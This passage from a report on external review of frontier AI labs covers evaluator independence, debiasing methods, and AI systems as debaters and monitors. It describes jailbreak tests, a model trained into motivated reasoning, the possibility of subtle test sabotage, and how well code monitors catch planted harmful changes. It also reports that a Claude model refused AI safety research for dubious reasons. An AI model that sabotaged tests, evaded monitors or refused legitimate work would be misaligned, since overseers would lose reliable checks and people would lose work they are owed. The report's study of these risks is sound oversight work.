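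Defenders of the arrangement can also point out that few people can do this work, and that it requires deep access. METR could ask detailed questions about private information, which is how it learned of the missing survey answer and prompted Anthropic to correct its account of how it had trained a model's written reasoning. A randomly chosen outsider might be more independent but would probably have missed both. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

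The shortage of qualified reviewers also limits how far labs could copy Gujarat's random assignment, which works when many firms can do the job. If only two organisations were qualified to assess a model's ability to automate research, a lab would get the one it would have chosen half the time, and both would know that they would soon assess the lab again.

A bigger difference is that a plant in Gujarat could lose its water and electricity if it failed to submit an audit, whereas Anthropic can stop inviting METR whenever it likes and would suffer only some embarrassment. As long as review is voluntary, an evaluator that insists on stricter terms may lose its access.

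Embedding evaluators in a lab sharpens the trade-off between access and independence. Employee-like access lets them watch a model being developed and talk to the people making decisions about it. But if closeness to a client makes auditors less independent, evaluators who work in Anthropic's offices every day are at greater risk than Gujarat's auditors, who spent about three days a year at each plant. Anthropic could reduce this risk by replacing the team regularly, as Gujarat's rules required, though each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

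Reuters reported that labs have discussed barring evaluators at one lab from working at another at the same time. This could make the problem worse, because an evaluator who sees only one lab can't compare it with others and may come to regard its habits as normal. The ban would protect trade secrets, and there is some reason to worry about leaks, since METR disclosed two security incidents this year, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

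METR's assessment of four companies in early 2026 limited the labs' influence in another way. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* explains that each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public version. An evaluator that works with four companies on the same terms also depends less on the goodwill of any one of them.

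### Rivals as reviewers

A lab has little reason to be lenient when it reviews a competitor. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models. OpenAI (2025) published its results for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside results for four of its own models.

The results were mixed, which makes them fairly credible. Claude models matched or slightly beat OpenAI's best model at keeping a password secret when users tried to trick them into revealing it. They did less well at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. On questions that tend to elicit made-up answers, they refused up to 70% of the time, which avoided errors but made them less useful.

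OpenAI also pointed out two problems with the comparison. In one jailbreak test, Claude did about as well as OpenAI's o3 model once researchers allowed for the automatic grader's mistakes. Claude's strong performance on a test of conflicting instructions was partly to be expected, because people had developed the attacks by trying them on OpenAI's models. The first correction helped a competitor and the second helped OpenAI, so the company wasn't only rechecking results it disliked.

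But rivals have their own reasons to hold back. Each lab knew the other was about to publish a report on its models, which gave both a reason to be polite. They also knew the public would compare the reports. Relations were also tense. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* notes that Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools that same month over an alleged breach of its terms of service.

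Access is the main limit on this kind of review. OpenAI tested Claude through the public interface, with some outside safeguards relaxed, and said that differences in access made an exact comparison difficult. A lab that redacts METR's evidence to avoid helping competitors won't share that evidence with a competitor reviewing its work. Rivals can therefore test how a released model behaves, but they can't judge whether a risk report fairly describes the company's internal data. Anthropic expected joint tests to be only a small part of its safety evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*.

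### What the law requires

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require them to use any. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that section. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach.

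The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that could cause large-scale harm. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Signing is voluntary but is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so.

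In the United States, companies have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | Surprise repeat checks | Pay for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | No | No |
| Gujarat, reformed | Random assignment | Central pool | Yes, 20% chance | Yes, from year two |
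| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | METR's donors | None announced | No |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | None announced | None announced |
| OpenAI–Anthropic tests, 2025 | The two labs | Each lab, for its own tests | No | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | The developer, if it uses one | Not specified | Not required | Not required |
| EU code of practice | The developer | Not specified | Not required, but the Commission can run its own evaluation | Not required |

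None of the AI arrangements uses random assignment, and only METR's has a source of money that the lab doesn't control. A shared fund would be the simplest change. If every large developer paid into it according to its revenue, and someone other than the developers chose the evaluators, Accenture could do the same work without billing Anthropic.

Repeat checks would be harder to organise but could be cheap. A second team with the same access could redo a randomly chosen fifth of an evaluator's analyses, without the evaluator knowing which. If the evaluator had slanted three analyses, the second team would have about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8<sup>3</sup>) of redoing at least one of them. A repeat check would have been particularly useful in November, when METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up depended heavily on the assumptions.

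Evaluators could also face planted problems, like those that would test a lab's own assessors and data checks. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever employs a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. The employer would then know the right answer, which a lab or a shared fund would also need to know before paying evaluators for accuracy. Nobody can pay a reviewer for correctly estimating a 1% chance of catastrophe, because a single outcome can't show that 1% was right.

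## Which methods of arguing against a conclusion improve judgement?

An independent reviewer can still accept a weak argument. One way to guard against this is to search for defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) and write counter-cases. Barrett and colleagues did both with DeepMind's safety case, but their review couldn't show how much this helped.

Psychologists have tested several simpler ways of arguing against a conclusion, comparing people who used them with people who didn't. Most of these experiments measured whether people became less confident, thought of more objections or treated both sides more evenly. These changes help only if the original conclusion was too confident or one-sided, and few of the experiments measured whether people ended up closer to the truth.

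### Considering the opposite

The method that takes the least effort is to ask what one would think if the evidence had pointed the other way. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared this with telling people to be fair. One of its experiments built on the 1979 study in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty each criticised research that went against them. The experimenters told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

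Lord and colleagues ran two experiments with only 150 participants in total. In one, asking people to be fair did little, but people who imagined the opposite result judged the evidence more evenly. In the other, people tested a guess about someone's personality, and considering the opposite again worked better than trying to be fair.

This fits Kunda's account of motivated reasoning. Telling people to be objective won't change what they do if they think they already are, but asking about the opposite result gives them something specific to check. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) suggests that asking about the opposite result also works by making people less certain.

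Later tests have found benefits of different sizes. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first figure one hears, and found that experts were less affected when they listed reasons why the figure might be wrong. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* found a small, inconsistent effect. Participants who had seen a high anchor put the chance of using a supplier again at 74%, compared with 68% for those who also considered the opposite, but the two groups' ratings of the supplier's service hardly differed.

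There is also some doubt about how much bias there was to correct. In the 1979 study, people on both sides said reading the evidence had made their views more extreme. According to *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, later researchers found the same when they asked people how their views had changed, but not when they measured the views themselves.

Considering the opposite also can't supply evidence that nobody collected. If a lab never tested its model with the tools customers will use, its staff can't learn how those tools would affect the score by imagining a different one.

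### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

People often see the faults in someone else's argument more easily than in their own, so some groups appoint a member as devil's advocate to attack the group's plan. In 1990, Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier laboratory experiments and found that groups did better with a devil's advocate than with an expert's recommendation alone.

Another option is dialectical inquiry, in which people build a rival plan on opposite assumptions and then debate both plans. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) compared this method with devil's advocacy in 25 groups. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans.

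A devil's advocate seems less useful than someone who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants discussed how much compensation someone should receive. Each participant favoured a low amount and learned that two others agreed. Another person, B, either agreed too, sincerely argued for a high amount, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The experimenters had written all the arguments in advance, and B's were identical whether B was sincere or playing a role. But the devil's advocate mainly led participants to think of more support for the view they already held.

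A follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), compared how a sincere dissenter and three devil's advocates affected the number and quality of solutions people produced. One advocate was known to believe the assigned position, one was known to reject it, and the group did not know what the third believed. The sincere dissenter did better than all three. Apparently, assigning the role weakens the effect of dissent even when the advocate holds the dissenting view.

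Charlan Nemeth says in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* (Behavioral Scientist) that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending. She adds that a sincere dissenter can free others to think for themselves even when the dissenter is wrong.

These experiments measured thoughts and ideas, not whether groups reached correct conclusions. A lab may also struggle to find a sincere dissenter, since people who reject its basic argument rarely apply to work there. It could invite an outside critic or ask staff privately whether they doubt a particular claim. Schwenk's results suggest that if nobody does, a devil's advocate is still better than no opposition.

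### Premortems

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and works out why. Collins describes the procedure, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007, in *The premortem*. The leader describes the plan and announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each member then writes down every reason they can think of, including any they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until the group has recorded them all, and the leader uses the list to improve the plan.

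Klein wrote that this kind of hindsight increases people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. He was citing a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, which found only that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. As Collins points out, the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. A team that lists more reasons may therefore not have found more real dangers.

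In 2010 Beth Veinott and colleagues asked 178 students to evaluate a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence in it about twice as much as listing either its drawbacks or its pros and cons. But the study couldn't show whether the lower confidence was more accurate.

Gallop and Bischoff came closer to measuring that in a 2016 experiment. They gave teams of experienced programme managers and engineers, 101 people in all, 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew what had gone wrong. Compared with teams that brainstormed, teams that held a premortem found more risks that expert judges rated both creative and plausible. They also more often found the serious problems that the people on the real project had missed.

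Premortems can also give people excuses. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 participants, who made sports predictions, set health goals or solved anagrams. A premortem made people less confident, especially compared with imagining success, but they blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. They were also no more likely to do anything to improve their results. A lab could reduce this problem by asking, for each imagined cause of failure, what the team itself would have done wrong and who will now fix it.

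### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have a more elaborate method called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons, American law required analysts to use structured techniques, of which ACH is one of the best known. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, describe its main steps:

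1. List all the possible explanations as the columns of a table, and the pieces of evidence as its rows.
2. Rate how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
3. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell the explanations apart.
4. Add up only the negative ratings. The explanation with the least evidence against it counts as the most likely.

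The last step of ACH is meant to stop analysts from collecting support for a favourite explanation, but it also discards useful information. Suppose an analyst scores how well five pieces of evidence fit two explanations, giving A scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and B scores of 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH favours B because the evidence against it is weaker, even though most of the evidence fits A very well and hardly bears on B.

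Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. They randomly chose half to receive a half-day's training in ACH and then use it. All the analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 clues and the size of each tribe. The correct answer was the Conda, with a 46% probability. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined how the analysts had reached their answers.

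| What analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well each clue separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Took the sizes of the tribes into account | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The analysts who used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) were more thorough in most ways but no more likely to choose the correct tribe. Mandel and colleagues found that the ACH group's probabilities were slightly less accurate than the untrained group's.

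Ignoring the sizes of the tribes may have made their judgements much less accurate. The published figures show that an analyst who weighed all 12 clues perfectly but forgot the sizes would have chosen the Acanda and given them a probability of 36%. The true probability was 8%, because the Acanda were only 5% of the population. A lab makes a similar mistake if it looks closely at a model's test results but forgets how often earlier models with similar results turned out to have the ability being tested.

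A statistical correction worked better than the training. Many analysts had given probabilities that didn't add up to 100%. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's figures to total 100%, then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61%. This takes almost no effort, although averaging can't remove a bias that everyone shares.

The experiment doesn't show that ACH is useless, because many of the trained analysts skipped steps and a longer course might have worked better. It was also a poor test of whether ACH reduces motivated reasoning, since nobody had any reason to prefer one tribe. In a test with criminal evidence, *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), participants also seem not to have used the method properly, and they did not show the bias that ACH is supposed to prevent.

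### Fixing the test before the result

Researchers can commit to a plan before they have any results, rather than correct a biased reading of the results afterwards. Some journals offer registered reports for this purpose. Before collecting data, researchers submit their hypothesis, methods and planned analysis, and reviewers can ask for changes. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the study whatever the result, as long as the researchers then follow it.

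*An Excess of Positive Results* (Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported their first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

Registration may not explain the whole gap, because researchers choose which studies to register. They may prefer registered reports for ideas they doubt, since the journal will publish a negative result. Many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, often because someone suspected the original finding was wrong. But only about half of the registered reports that tested new ideas had positive results, so replications can't be the main explanation.

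The 96% rate of positive results in the ordinary papers is suspicious even without a comparison. In psychology, a study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect would count as well designed. If every hypothesis in those papers were true and every study were that good, only 80% of the results would be positive. Some researchers or journals must have left out negative results, or researchers adjusted their analyses until the results were positive.

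People also change their standards to suit the answer they want. Axt and To cite a hiring experiment in which people who committed to their criteria before seeing the candidates showed no gender bias. Without that commitment, people could decide that whatever qualifications the man had were the important ones.

The invented lab from the earlier sections had already promised to hold back any model that solved at least half of 40 virology problems. That left the head of testing free to decide which problems to drop and when to stop checking. A fuller plan could fix these things in advance:

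- **The test.** The plan names the problems, the software tools and the number of attempts. Two people check all 40 problems for leaks and crashes without knowing which ones the model solved.
- **The threshold.** The model reaches the threshold if it solves at least half of the problems that remain. If fewer than 30 remain, the lab treats the model as having reached it.
- **The response.** If the model reaches the threshold, the lab holds it back until the new safeguards are ready. The plan names the person who must stop the release.
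- **Changes.** The lab can change the plan later, but it must also publish the verdict that the original plan would have given.

The lab gives the plan to an outside reviewer before anyone runs the test. The model in the original example scores 53% with both the leaks and the crashes removed, so the lab would have to hold it back.

Anthropic set a threshold of 0.6 in advance for Claude Opus 4.6's research tasks, but its February report lists no action that a higher score would trigger. When the model scored just above the threshold, the company could turn to other evidence.

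A lab can still bias a registered plan by choosing an easy test, which is why journals ask reviewers to criticise the methods first. Nobody has compared AI labs that register their tests with labs that don't, so the evidence for registering them comes from other fields.

### Adversarial collaboration

Opponents can also design a test together, in what is called an adversarial collaboration. They agree on a question to which they expect different answers, write down their predictions, and often ask a neutral person to oversee the work. This makes it harder for either side to dismiss the result by attacking the method.

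The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, tried a version of this for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. They spent eight weeks discussing the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

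The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the groups by only about one percentage point out of roughly twenty.

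The groups had different expectations about how the world would change over many decades, and no event before 2030 could settle that. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The two groups agreed more about the next thousand years. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would have severe effects on humanity in that time, such as extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being.

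The study was small and had no comparison group, and its organisers chose people who disagreed strongly. The discussions also took place in 2023, when AI systems were much weaker. The study doesn't show that adversarial collaboration fails on narrower questions. A lab and its critics are more likely to settle whether a particular monitor works than whether building frontier AI is wise.

### Can AI do the reviewing?

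Qualified human reviewers are scarce, and AI systems can read far more than people can, so one proposal is to have two AI systems argue opposite sides while a person judges. Supporters hope that the honest side will usually win, because false claims are easier to attack than to defend. In an encouraging 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people who judged AI debates about stories they had not read answered 88% of questions correctly, compared with 60% without the debates.

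*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested what happens when one side of a debate uses rhetorical tricks. The researchers generated 68 debates about detective stories, in which one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, they rewrote one side's arguments to make them longer, fill them with jargon, add logical fallacies or exploit anchoring. Then 369 people each judged one debate and earned a bonus if they chose the culprit.

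The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. They helped the false side as well as the true one. The experiment was too small to show which of the four tricks worked. Speaking order mattered more, since judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The average of the two, 52%, suggests that judges did little better than chance.

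Only 30% of judges correctly identified which side was using a trick, and those judges chose that side less often than the others did. Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Both results suggest ways to help judges, but they may only reflect that careful readers were better at spotting tricks and noticing evidence.

The researchers had good reason to expect an effect, because they kept only tricks that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. They also told the AI debaters which tricks to use, so the study doesn't show how often AI systems would use them unprompted.

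People may also defer to an AI system that is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) asked 192 people difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants could question an AI model they knew was right most of the time. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but people who consulted it were right only 71%.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made no clear difference to their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model got wrong. This is promising because a reviewer is most needed in those cases. However, the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, and these participants' probability estimates were less accurate overall.

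In another study, by Recchia and colleagues, 106 people each answered 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes per question checking the AI's answer online. Half of them received the AI's own suggestions about what to check. Those who received suggestions were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. After their research, both groups were more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones. The models used are now far out of date, but a more reliable AI could make this problem worse by giving people fewer reasons to doubt it.

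#### When the AI's own reasoning is motivated

Replacing the human judge with an AI doesn't avoid motivated reasoning. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to favour particular choices, such as a safe option over a risky one, and gave it written principles that required the opposite. As training went on, the model increasingly ignored the principles and twisted them in its reasoning to fit its choice. In one case, it was supposed to seek the highest payoff and accept risk, but it chose the safe option and wrote that a guaranteed outcome was itself the highest reward.

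Howe and Carroll asked another small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to rate how genuine this reasoning was. With one set of instructions, it missed about 20% of the motivated reasoning, which a larger model could identify. With stricter instructions, it seemed to flag a lot of genuine reasoning as motivated too.

In a few cases, the reasoning persuaded the judge to mark as correct an answer that plainly broke the principles, but the judge marked the same answer wrong when it saw it without the reasoning. An obvious precaution is to have a reviewer, human or AI, judge the conclusion and the raw evidence before reading the argument. The models in this experiment were weak by today's standards. Most stronger models available at the time could detect the motivated reasoning, but stronger models may also produce more convincing arguments.

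#### Claude as a judge of Claude

Labs already rely on AI reviewers. In its February risk report, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models had conducted or scored several of its alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic trusted these models mainly because people had spent dozens of hours reviewing their output. It also argued that Opus 4.5 was unlikely to have subtly sabotaged the tests, because that model had behaved as expected in ordinary use.

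The human review is the better reason, though Anthropic did not say how many errors the review found. Good behaviour in ordinary use is weaker evidence, because sabotage subtle enough to escape notice in a test might also escape notice in ordinary use. The UK's AI Security Institute had also found that Opus 4.5 sometimes refused to help with AI safety research for dubious reasons, though Anthropic thought such refusals were rare and easy to get around. Even without sabotage, two Claude models may share blind spots because Anthropic trains them in similar ways.

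Anthropic did measure how well one of its AI reviewers worked. Opus 4.5 monitored the code that AI agents wrote inside the company, and staff tested it on records of harmful actions that they had made up or obtained from others. It caught 91% of 187 subtle attacks and at least 98% of the attacks in two smaller sets. In everyday use it raised about 10,000 alerts a week, so another Claude model removed the likely false alarms. Claude then summarised the rest for a researcher, who also read about 20 full records a week. Anthropic had not tested the model that filtered the alerts. If that model discarded a fifth of the real attacks that Opus 4.5 flagged, the two together would catch about 73% of subtle attacks (0.91 × 0.8).

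### A worked review

Suppose a lab wants to let an AI agent change its training code without a person approving each change. Another AI system will monitor the agent, and the lab claims that this monitor catches at least 90% of harmful changes. As evidence, the lab reports that the monitor caught 48 of the 50 harmful changes that staff planted.

Five outside reviewers read the claim and the test results but not yet the lab's argument. Without talking to one another, they write down how likely they think the claim is to be true. Their answers are 85%, 75%, 70%, 45% and 25%, which average 60%.

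They then ask what they would have said if the monitor had caught only 30 of the 50 changes. One says she would have asked who wrote the changes, since unusual ones could have made the monitor look worse than it is. That question matters just as much when the monitor catches 48. They learn that the engineers who built the monitor wrote all 50 changes, so those engineers may have planted the kinds it was built to catch.

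The reviewer who wrote 25% thinks the monitor will miss harmful changes that an agent spreads across several files. He sincerely doubts the claim, so nobody needs to play devil's advocate. He and the monitor's lead engineer design a new test, in which two programmers who have never seen the monitor will write 100 harmful changes, half of them spread across several files. If the monitor catches less than 92% of the 100, a person will still have to approve every change.

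They check whether this test could distinguish a good monitor from a bad one. A monitor that catches 97% of harmful changes would almost always pass, while one that catches 85% would pass only about 3% of the time. If those were the only two possibilities, a pass would raise the reviewers' average estimate from 60% to about 98%, and a failure would lower it below 1%.

The reviewers also use an AI model from a different company to look for mistakes in the software that runs the test. They first plant ten mistakes in a copy, and the model finds seven. It then finds none in the real software. If the reviewers had put the chance of a serious mistake at 20%, this result should lower it to about 7%. Because some risk remains, one of them still checks the most important parts by hand.

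The monitor catches 81 of the 100 changes. Its lead engineer objects that some of the 19 it missed were harmless. The lab had planned for this objection, so a programmer who doesn't know which changes the monitor caught checks all 100. She rejects six as harmless, four that the monitor missed and two that it caught. The corrected score is 79 out of 94, or 84%, so people must still approve every change. The lab can improve the monitor and test it again, but it will need 100 new changes because its engineers have now seen the old ones.
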